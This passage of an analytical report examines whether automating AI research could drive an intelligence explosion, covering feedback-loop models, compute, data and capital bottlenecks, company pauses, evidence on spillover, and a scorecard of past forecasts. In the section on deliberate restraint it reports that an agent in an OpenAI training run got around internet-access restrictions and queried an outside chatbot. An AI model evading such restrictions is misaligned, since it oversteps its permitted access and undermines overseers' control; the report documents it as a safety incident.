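The calculation so far covers one company improving its software with fixed resources. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback between fields of research and through the economy. For example, better AI can help design better chips, which make AI research more productive. It can also increase output and revenue, which pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if none could alone.

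A simple simulation based on trends in AI progress starts with AI having fully automated software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. It reached a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as automation of the remaining tasks advanced fast enough. Because full automation of software research is an assumption of the simulation, the result is not evidence about when that will happen. The economic loop is also slow, since a company has to earn or raise money for chips and then wait for someone to build them.

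Cunningham and colleagues describe another loop, in which better methods of running finished models give researchers more AI labour from the same chips. This could push the total above one even if the main loop alone falls below one. This second loop looks weak so far. In METR's experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, spending more on AI agents stopped helping much after a few thousand dollars per run, whereas human contributors kept finding improvements.

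Companies can also speed up one another's progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models laboratories that learn from each other's publications, software and staff. Suppose each of three laboratories has an internal loop of 0.7, and an advance at either of the others adds 0.2. Each laboratory's gains would fade if it worked alone, but the combined loop is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1, so their gains would grow.

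Burtsev compares three imaginary networks of laboratories. Laboratories that share freely go from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, and closed laboratories take 6.1 years. The sharing laboratories are faster even though they put 20% less effort into research. The numbers are illustrative, but information that helps rivals go faster can strengthen the self-improvement loop for the whole industry. This mechanism supports one of McCandlish's reasons for redacting METR's report.

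### Why acceleration may stop

All of these conditions describe the loop at one moment. Its strength can fall as AI uses up the improvements it is best at finding. Suppose AI has automated all software research, the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, and *r* then falls from 1.6 to 0.6:

| Doubling | *r* since the previous doubling | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| First | – | 4.5 months |
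| Second | 1.6 | 3.5 months |
| Third | 1.3 | 3.0 months |
| Fourth | 1.0 | 3.0 months |
| Fifth | 0.8 | 3.5 months |
| Sixth | 0.6 | 5.6 months |

Progress speeds up until the third doubling and then slows. By the end, the company's software is 64 times as efficient as it was 23 months earlier. This is a growth spurt, as Cunningham and colleagues use the term. It would be a very large change, though far short of an unlimited explosion.

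Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts to end either because AI improves only some of the processes that training needs or because an algorithm is close to a natural limit. For example, if a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed. They expect the largest gains where people can easily check a change, such as making finished models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of networks.

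Burtsev uses a model to show how much a brief spurt can matter. In it, the strength of the loop is the potential gain from better AI, times the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next model, divided by how quickly research gets harder. The loop strengthens as AI improves, because more of the AI's work reaches the next model, then weakens as the remaining ideas run out.

To compare scenarios, he assumes that without any feedback, AGI would arrive in 24 years, in line with expert surveys that point to about 2050:

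| Feedback from AI to AI research | Years until AGI | Years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 96 |
| Loop always below one | 21 | 74 |
| Loop slightly above one for a time | 13 | 25 |
| Stronger temporary loop | 8 | 11 |
| Strongest loop | 4.5 | 5 |

In the third scenario, the loop starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and falls below one again well before AGI. Superintelligence still arrives 71 years earlier than without feedback. Much of that gain comes from the time the loop spends just below one, when it already multiplies progress several times over. Burtsev chose the loop's strengths to illustrate different outcomes and has no direct measurements of them, so the dates are not forecasts. But the comparison shows that crossing one matters less than it sounds.

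A loop whose strength has just passed one may also be hard to notice. Burtsev argues that it looks like ordinary acceleration, and that a company that spends heavily can progress quickly with a weak loop. The length of the development cycle also limits how fast the gains can grow. If the loop has a strength of 1.5 and an improvement takes half a year to reach the next model, its effect can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year, however much research the company does.

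Eth and Davidson suggest possible ways around this obstacle. They note that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the cycle itself could keep getting shorter. Ord expects the shortening to stop at some point, but he thinks the growth rate might by then have risen from its human pace to a much faster machine pace. It could stay there for a while, until AI approaches some limit and progress levels off.

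Ord also warns against reading too much into a measured loop strength. A value above one is evidence for an explosion and a value below one is evidence against it, but the value can change later. Near one, small differences lead to very different futures, and the available measurements are much too rough to detect them. He suggests that policymakers could require leading companies to report how long their development cycles are. Cycle length would be easier to measure than how research effort responds to capability, and a rapidly shrinking cycle would be a useful warning.

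### Good's "unquestionably"

Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow rests on the unstated premise that machines get better at research faster than the research gets harder. If *r* is 0.5, that premise is false. Each machine still designs a better successor, but each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so improvement continues indefinitely without an explosion.

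A blog post from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, gives an example with even slower growth. If a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of that intelligence, a machine that scores 1,000,000 gains points only twice as fast as one that scores 1,000. Growth is then only slightly faster than linear. The post calls it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess.

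The comparison with chess is weaker than it looks, because the returns depend on how playing strength is measured. Ord notes that chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard player rating. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The example therefore shows that Good's conclusion could be false, but not that machine design follows the same pattern.

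The models support only a conditional version of Good's claim. Fully automated research would accelerate progress only for as long as *r* stayed above one or other loops made up the difference. An explosion in the strict sense would also have to meet Ord's condition that the generation time shrinks towards zero. On present estimates of *r*, a temporary acceleration after full automation is a serious possibility, but the evidence does not justify calling it clearly more likely than not.

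Much of what worried later writers about Good's argument does not depend on research continuing to speed up. Ord observes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human rate. Society would have a tenth of the usual time to notice and respond to problems.

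## What could hold the loop back

Suppose AI makes 80% of the work in a research project ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A 100-day project would then take 28 days, making it about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the unchanged part would still take 20 days, so the project could never be more than five times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI does it 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI does it instantly |
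|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

A company whose AI speeds up 80% of the work would gain more from extending the same speedup to 90% than from making the AI infinitely fast at the original 80%. Bottlenecks did not stop explosive growth in the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues because automation kept reaching new tasks. The arithmetic also depends on every project needing the same mix of work, but a company can change the mix, for example by having people check a sample of results instead of all of them.

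Judgement is the part of research most likely to keep needing people, but the evidence on how long it will do so is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-written research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and another, of four attempts at autonomous research, that found weaknesses in both taste and execution. The high ratings show only that the ideas looked promising before anyone had tried them. Even if human judgement is still needed, a few people can direct a great deal of work, so it limits the pace only if each decision takes a long time or too many decisions reach the same people.

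### Chips for experiments

Companies already use most of their research chips for work other than final training runs. OpenAI's share was an estimated 90% in 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues cite similar shares for Chinese companies. The 90% includes all training that did not directly shape a public product, not only tests of new ideas. This spending shows that companies find such work worth paying for, but it doesn't show whether more researchers could make up for fewer chips.

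Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can easily make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other, as with bakers and ovens. If researchers and chips are substitutes, a million AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on today's hardware, but if they are strong complements, most of those researchers would be idle while they waited for chips.

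Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the parameter Kwa used for code and other research work. Values below one mean complements. With a standard formula that gives labour and compute equal weight, and with the number of chips fixed, the pace of research rises as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
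| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 2 | 270 times | No limit |

The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses the value in the third row and estimates a maximum speedup of about 30 times. At that pace, a year's progress would take less than two weeks. A compute bottleneck can therefore still allow a very large acceleration, unless the elasticity is well below one.

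Chan and colleagues argue that a larger workforce could matter a lot because progress would slow dramatically with only a tenth of today's researchers. But adding researchers may change the pace less than removing them. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 90% cut in researchers slows progress by more than 80%, while a tenfold increase makes it only 1.8 times as fast.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from changes in their relative prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily substitute one for the other will spend a larger share of its budget on compute. If the two are complements, the share spent on researchers will rise instead. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. One reason is data quality. Public headcounts, for example, include many employees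 who do no research.

It is unclear what to count as the compute input, so better data alone would not solve the problem. If a useful experiment must be nearly as large as a frontier training run, a company whose compute and training runs both grow tenfold can run no more experiments than before. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to training runs, but the data do not rule one out if small experiments remain informative.

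The same uncertainty affects the best historical argument against a bottleneck. The ratio of labour to compute in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude. If the two were strong complements, one of them should have become a hard limit, but neither has. In a discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the essay's author called this argument "pretty compelling" against the simple formula, but less powerful if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. Because the number of such experiments has not risen with compute, Tom Davidson lowered his median estimate of *r*, the return to research effort, to about 3, which is still higher than the estimates Chan and colleagues use. He also noted that the problem does not affect improvements made after the main training run.

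Those who expect an explosion reply that better researchers get more from each experiment, because they can choose more informative tests, stop bad runs early and predict from small models what will work in large ones. TasteVal gives this reply some support, since Opus 5.5 matched its human reference with less than half the experimental compute. Chan and colleagues add that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, and that more research might improve the method. But the saving in TasteVal was only about a factor of two, on tasks that gave quick results. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, the agents wasted experiments on tests that could not answer their questions.

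If the share of OpenAI's research compute going to coding agents really grew 100-fold in six months, the company must have judged that more AI labour was worth having fewer chips for other research. But the share probably started very small, so the growth is weak evidence of how far the company could take that trade-off.

### An experiment on substitution

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are the best way to improve on the existing evidence. A company could randomly give some research teams more labour, others more compute, and others more of both, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute,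 or both.

Doubling research labour may be too small a change to show how easily labour can substitute for compute. With compute fixed and equal weights on the two, doubling labour makes research 1.33 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and 1.46 times as fast if it is 2. Few companies could measure research progress precisely enough to tell these apart. Ten times the labour would make research 1.8 times as fast at the lower elasticity and 4.3 times as fast at the higher one. Companies could afford that increase by using AI agents, but the result would apply to people only if agents and people need compute in the same way.

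### Algorithms that need larger training runs

The estimates of the loop's strength assume that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues challenged this assumption in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025). According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's team found that pre-training became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at frontier scale, but only 1.5 times as efficient at small scale. Over five years, efficiency would grow nearly 100-fold at the faster rate and less than 8-fold at the slower one.

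An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware could stall if better algorithms need larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. If AI researchers then raise algorithm quality to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000 because the training runs are too small to use the better algorithms. Once compute also reaches 1,000, capability rises to 1,000,000.

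Davidson also suggests that historical values of *r* may be too high for a company with fixed hardware. Each time researchers got more hardware, they could look for algorithms that had been impossible to try before, and the easiest ones to find may have accounted for much of the progress. A company that stopped adding chips would run out of these.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms that favour large training runs because they expected the runs to keep growing, and so had little reason to look for algorithms suited to a fixed amount of compute. An AI told to improve itself on fixed hardware might instead find methods that make ever better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

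The reply is plausible, but nobody has shown how fast progress in that direction would be. The 1.5-fold rate might understate it, because the companies with the most researchers have concentrated on large models. The issue is less pressing for the next year or two, because training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year and new algorithms that need larger runs are likely to get them. If that growth stopped, progress from compute and from new algorithms could slow together.

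### The time needed to retrain

An AI that designed the next model in a day would still have to wait three months or more for the training run to finish before the new model could help with research. This wait is the main obstacle to shortening what Ord calls the generation time.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson argue that more efficient algorithms could shorten training runs. But a company has to choose how to use each gain. If training becomes four times as efficient, the company can train the same model in a quarter of the time, use four times the effective compute in the same time, or halve the length of the run and double the effective compute. To halve the run and double the effective compute with every generation, researchers would have to find a fourfold gain in three months, then another in six weeks and a third in three weeks.

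Companies can also keep improving one model through post-training, without repeating the longest stage of training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much this or greater efficiency can help.

Training runs can overlap too. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed runs for its Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. So even if each run takes three months, finished models can appear more often than that. But overlap speeds up the loop less, because a model can only help design runs that have not yet started.

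### Data

Models have learned mostly from internet text and expert demonstrations. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Expert demonstrations may also become less useful as models surpass the experts.

The risk of a data shortage depends on what algorithmic progress consists of. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's claim that most of it is progress in data, such as better filtering of pre-training text and better examples for post-training. They think filtering gives a one-time boost. Other researchers they cite argue that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage much less likely.

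In mathematics and programming, models already generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. They may be able to learn AI research the same way, since agents can try a change and measure whether it helps. AI can also help design the tasks that models train on, so the loop would produce some of its own data. In fields such as biology, where feedback comes from slow and costly experiments, data could remain scarce even if AI research had plenty. There are hardly any public figures on what companies spend on data, so outsiders can't tell whether it is already getting more expensive.

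### Power and capital

Cunningham and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. That growth requires money, electricity and places to build. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion.

Chan and colleagues write that frontier AI companies are spending more capital, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Much of the money comes from investors who expect future profits, so funding could shrink before any technical limit appeared.

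Revenue has so far grown quickly enough to reassure investors. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total, since its revenue grew about tenfold a year while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing that fast once it accounts for most of the revenue.

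Nobody can sustain such rates for long without a much larger economy. An industry that spent $100 billion a year on compute and tripled its spending annually would be spending $24 trillion a year after five years, which is most of what the US economy now produces in a year. AI might enlarge the economy enough to pay for more compute, but that would happen slowly. Cheaper chips would help for a while. A shortage of capital is therefore more likely to slow progress in the 2030s than in 2027.

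### Deliberate restraint

Companies can also choose to slow down, and two did so briefly in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause, announced in August, in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

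OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The company paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI's August pauses ended within weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra has appeared since September, which suggests that OpenAI has also lifted at least part of the later pause.

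A two-week pause makes little difference to the loop, because it takes up only about 4% of a year. A company that progresses at twice its old speed would have to stop for half of every year to return to its old average. Restraint did not visibly slow Anthropic either. ETV Bharat points out that METR was studying the company when Amodei called for a slower pace. Anthropic completed two more of the training runs in METR's data between August and October.

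A company that paused for longer would fall behind its rivals, so a pause probably needs an agreement or a law to have a large effect. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with it. Governments can also slow progress indirectly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even minor obstacles to releasing models would reduce revenue and therefore the money for more compute.

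Some forecasts leave all of this out by assuming that companies develop AI as fast as is feasible. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027, for example, applies only if nobody deliberately slows development down. Such a forecast helps in judging what the technology allows, but it is not the overall probability of the event. Suppose a forecaster thinks full automation by some date has a 60% chance if nobody restrains development, and that there is a 30% chance of restraint strong enough to delay it past that date. The overall probability is then 70% of 60%, or 42%.

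The two numbers may also depend on each other. Rapid progress makes alarming incidents more likely, and incidents led to OpenAI's pauses, so restraint may be most likely when full automation would otherwise come soonest. But competition could make restraint less likely then, since a company that believes it is close to automating research has more to lose by stopping.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

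METR checked several of these limits against Anthropic's internal data and found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, training compute, experimental compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. According to thezvi, METR concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration because it had observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns.

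METR had little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks kept changing as it received more detailed information, and it warned that it might be missing important ones. According to the Indian Express, METR described its flow of information as relatively narrow. Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot tell which bottleneck METR changed its mind about, or in which direction.

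METR's finding also doesn't rule out every bottleneck. A company can keep making fast progress while a shortage of chips prevents it from speeding up further. METR's list of four limits doesn't include deliberate restraint or training time. The 12 months end in autumn 2027, before the projected shortage of internet data and probably before the size of the economy limits spending. The finding is therefore relevant to forecasts for 2027, but it gives little reason to expect the loop to remain unobstructed through 2030.

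## Whether gains on easily checked tasks carry over to other work

Even if nothing gets in the way of the loop, it might mainly make AI better at the work that keeps the loop going. Models could cut training costs faster and faster while becoming only a little more useful to a hospital or a law firm. That would change AI companies enormously, but many other people might hardly notice.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

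Cunningham and colleagues call abilities that help improve algorithms "narrow" and those that add to economic output "broad". Better algorithms can raise both, but only narrow abilities help find further improvements. Of the two, only narrow abilities therefore enter the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency, and that acceleration could continue even if models never got better at other work.

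Faster gains in algorithmic efficiency accelerate broad capabilities only if each gain keeps adding enough to them. Suppose efficiency doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three. If each doubling makes AI 8% more useful for other work, growth in its usefulness also accelerates. But if the increases in usefulness shrink from 8% to 4% and then to 2%, usefulness grows by about two-thirds of a percent a month throughout, even though algorithms are improving four times as fast by the end.

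Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Ordinary scaling might be enough for models to surpass human researchers at improving algorithms, while a shortage of data holds them back in other fields. Their best guess is that a given gain in efficiency has so far kept adding about the same amount to capability. But they base this on Epoch's index, and benchmarks consist largely of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so broad capabilities could be falling behind without affecting the index much.

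The best evidence of acceleration, METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled, also covers only well-specified tasks. Lorica considers it unclear how far the finding extends to more complex work. The acceleration could be limited to well-specified tasks.

Calling such an acceleration "narrow" is slightly misleading, because Cunningham and colleagues expect it to cover many easily verified tasks, including much of programming and mathematics.

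### A loop the economy barely notices

Suppose the loop runs this way for several years. Each model finds cheaper ways to train the next. AI solves old math problems and helps computational chemists discover new materials. But it hardly improves at deciding what to build, winning over customers or noticing when a plan is failing, so businesses still need people to do these things. Software gets cheaper, but the economy as a whole grows about as slowly as before.

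Current surveys of businesses are consistent with the early years of such a world. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. But firms that are slow to adopt AI would give the same answers even if models were already good at broad work.

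A self-improvement loop confined to AI research might also run short of money, because the investors who pay for the chips expect AI to be useful far beyond that field.

### How narrow gains could spread

The main argument that gains will carry over is that work on a narrow task can produce a method that is useful more generally. An AI trying only to raise a benchmark score might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, or one that lets a model keep learning while people use it. Either would help in fields where data are scarce, and this scarcity is the main reason to expect broad capabilities to lag.

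Cunningham and colleagues think it is also plausible that agents will be good at concrete improvements but poor at breakthroughs of this kind. The loop would then mostly produce more narrow progress. An agent that works by trial and error can find a better way of learning only if some test rewards it, so companies would need a reliable test of how well a model learns in unfamiliar situations.

So far, models do much worse when people judge the result than when a computer does. According to METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, software maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' code changes that pass the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. In METR's November tests, staff also found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

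### Discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms

If AI's skills are spreading, people should be making more discoveries of many kinds. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for this in August 2026, in METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). They collected public records of discoveries in three fields and looked for a change in pace around January 2026. These are some of their series:

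| Series | Earlier pace | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| Vulnerabilities in Microsoft products | 1,243 in 2025 | 1,927 by 11 August |
| New preprints in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
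| Playing strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 Elo points a year | No acceleration |

The rise is sharpest in security, where a reported flaw is easy to check by testing whether an attack that uses it works. Finding a flaw with a model can also take little expertise. Anthropic says that engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

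The counts overstate the practical effect. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security company VulnCheck reported that the number of known vulnerabilities rose 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose only 10%. Attackers may exploit more of them later, since attacks often come months or years after a flaw becomes public.

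It is also unclear how much of the rise is due to AI. Discoverers credited AI for about 11% of the Firefox flaws and 1.3% of Microsoft's, though some may not have mentioned using it. Companies are also spending far more on looking for flaws. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

Progress on algorithms has not clearly accelerated, which is more surprising. METR tracked seven problems, including the NanoGPT speedrun, data compression and the theoretical speed of matrix multiplication. Most are easy for a computer to score, and they resemble the work that drives the self-improvement loop. Progress on them should have been among the first to speed up if AI were simply getting better at everything easy to check. AI had contributed records only to NanoGPT and a similar contest in image recognition. Stockfish's developers had credited a language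 model with a single change, which made the chess program 0.6% faster.

METR calls the result "somewhat of a puzzle" because a research team reported in January that a simple, cheap method had beaten the best known results on five optimisation problems. Possible explanations are that people spend less on AI for these problems than for security, or that the problems are harder for models. AI companies may also be making such discoveries and keeping them secret, since they have good reason to hide methods that make training cheaper. Secrecy would explain the lack of published progress in training methods, but it is less likely to explain the lack of progress in chess.

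AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain despite its checks. Many small errors would not erase the large differences in security, but they could more easily change the findings on mathematics.

### What the mathematical results show

Counting papers says little about discovery, so METR also checked five well-known lists of open problems. People working with AI had solved three problems on them in 2026, if one counts half of a two-part problem:

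- Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns when polynomials can undo the effect of other polynomials. It was on the list of problems for the next century that Stephen Smale drew up in 1998.
- Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled Problem 44 on Ben Green's list of 100 open problems, with a negative answer.
- OpenAI's Astra constructed a "non-sofic" group, roughly one that finite permutations cannot approximate, which answered half of Green's Problem 100.

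METR counts all three as solved, but as of August Green had not marked the two on his list as solved. Mathematicians can often check a counterexample by direct calculation, whereas a long proof may take specialists months to read. After METR's count, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. An announced proof is established only once independent mathematicians accept it or software checks every step.

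METR considers these three results weak evidence of acceleration. Mathematicians solved 13 of Green's problems from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year, so two or three in part of a year could be due to chance. The number of solutions rose more clearly for Paul Erdős's much longer list of problems, but METR had to guess when each one was solved from the year of the paper cited. That number also rose in 2024, before AI received credit for many solutions, and METR has no good explanation for that.

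Even a large speed-up in mathematics would show only limited spillover. Models have gone from exercises with known answers to questions that nobody had answered, though as recently as April 2025 Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he knew of no discovery by a language model. But people or software can still check a proof, and mathematics is on the narrow side by Cunningham and colleagues' definition. The results are better evidence that AI could keep improving algorithms than that it will get better at management or medicine.

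People also still supply some of the judgement. An Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude produced a new result, but not a proof. METR points out that such simple prompts can hide the expertise that people put into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer.

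### More code than finished software

Software development offers a more direct test, because a project includes both code that a computer can test and decisions that it cannot. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because a comparison group from the same period would have included many people who used AI privately.

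The table shows how much each kind of tool increased developers' output 21 to 30 weeks after they adopted it. A commit is a saved set of related changes, a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project, and a release is a published version.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | About 1,630% |
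| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | About 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | About 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | About 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing pull requests. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at the next stage, so the two are strong complements. Under the equal-weight formula used earlier for researchers and chips, unlimited help from AI would raise a stage's output by only 26% if people did no more work than before.

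The comparison of 180% with 30% slightly exaggerates the decline. Autonomous agents could not publish releases, so their effect on releases had to be zero. Without them, commits rose by about 145% and releases by the same 30%, which is still a large gap. Developers may also now put more into each release, which a count of releases would not capture.

A greater limitation is that the measurements end in December 2025. Among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the effect on commits rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out late that year. Models have improved a great deal since, and the study doesn't show whether releases have caught up with commits.

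Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. Developers had published more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Either the additional apps were poor or people needed more time to discover them, but the data do not show which.

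The study leaves out software that companies write only for themselves, including nearly everything an AI laboratory uses for research. A laboratory can use a faster training program without having to win customers for it. The results are therefore stronger evidence that narrow gains reach the economy slowly than that the self-improvement loop is weak.

### Series to follow

Spillover would show up soonest in work that people judge but don't first have to buy or adopt. If new models keep improving on automatic tests for two years, but maintainers would still reject about half of the changes that pass and METR's staff still find no AI-designed evaluation useful, spillover is weak or absent. If maintainers would accept nearly all the changes and METR starts using some of the designs, AI's judgement is improving too. METR would need to introduce new tasks regularly, because a company could train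 a model to please these judges.

The comparison also needs a measure of progress on easily checked tasks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a larger version of FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems. Rapid progress there with little change in the judged work would be the clearest sign of a narrow acceleration. The rate at which the chess engine Stockfish improves would show whether AI's skill at optimisation extends to problems on which AI companies spend little. An increase in that rate from 50 to 100 Elo points a year would be easy to detect.

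Repeating the GitHub study with the tools of 2026 and 2027 would show whether software releases are catching up with the amount of code written. Measuring how much people use new apps would show whether customers benefit.

Surveys of executives are less useful for a two-year test. If firms reported productivity gains far above the 1.4% they expect, that would be strong evidence that AI had become good at broad work. But two more years without an effect would prove little, because firms can take much longer to reorganise around a new technology.

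## How earlier forecasts turned out

A forecast can be scored only if it names a date and an event that other people can check. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) describes a good standard for its yearly forecasts. Each has a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and nobody edits the wording afterwards. The report's team graded its own ten forecasts for 2025 and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

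The table marks each forecast as met, missed, ambiguous or not yet due. The mark depends on the forecast's original wording, even if the forecaster later explained it differently. A statement that something will "probably" happen counts as a forecast, but a statement that it "may" or "could" happen does not, because it is true whatever happens. If a company announces that it has reached a goal by its own definition and measurements, the forecast counts as ambiguous.

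This section does not count forecasts worded with "may," which excludes some misses and some hits by lab leaders. In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce, but most companies saw no such change. Two months later, Amodei said that during 2025 Anthropic "may" reach the risk level at which it requires stronger safeguards against help with biological weapons, and it did.

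| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Missed |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine exists | End of the 20th century | Missed |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a person can do | 1985 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, July 2020 | AI is vastly smarter than humans | July 2025 | Missed |
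| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI is smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Mark Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI can do the job of a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Ambiguous |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of the code at Anthropic | September 2025 | Ambiguous |
| The same statement | AI writes 90% of the code in the industry | September 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, June 2025 | AI systems can produce novel insights | End of 2026 | Met |
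| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern exists | September 2026 | Ambiguous |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A model scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | Missed |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | The leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | Missed |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | The leading AI company has annualised revenue of $18 billion | End of 2025 | Met |
| Ryan Greenblatt, for 2026 | AI speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 | End of 2026 | Not yet due |

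### Forecasts from the early years of AI

In the 1965 article that set out his argument for an intelligence explosion, Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. That error is only weak evidence about his judgement, since anyone who gives events a probability of just over half should be wrong almost half the time. His claim that such a machine would start an explosion remains untested, because nobody has built one.

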